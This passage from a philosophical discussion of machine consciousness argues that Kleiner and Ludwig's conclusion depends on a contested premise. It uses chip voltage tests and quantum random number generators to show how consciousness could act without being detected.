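Many people, including physicalists and epiphenomenalists, reject the condition that Kleiner and Ludwig's conclusion depends on. None of the experiments so far gives a good reason to think either group is wrong. Someone could also accept that consciousness changes what happens in brains without accepting that it must do so everywhere it occurs.

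Engineers check that a chip's voltages stay within the ranges that represent 0 and 1, but they don't check every electron. Consciousness could alter the paths of some electrons without turning a 0 into a 1, and the chip would still pass its tests. The chip might then be conscious, but its consciousness would make no difference to what the program did.

The argument is also weaker for a computer that takes random numbers from a quantum device. Independent agencies had tested the generator that Maier and colleagues used, and they would presumably have treated a strong bias as a fault. But if a mind selected the results without changing their odds, as Gambini and Pullin suppose, the generator would still pass every such test.
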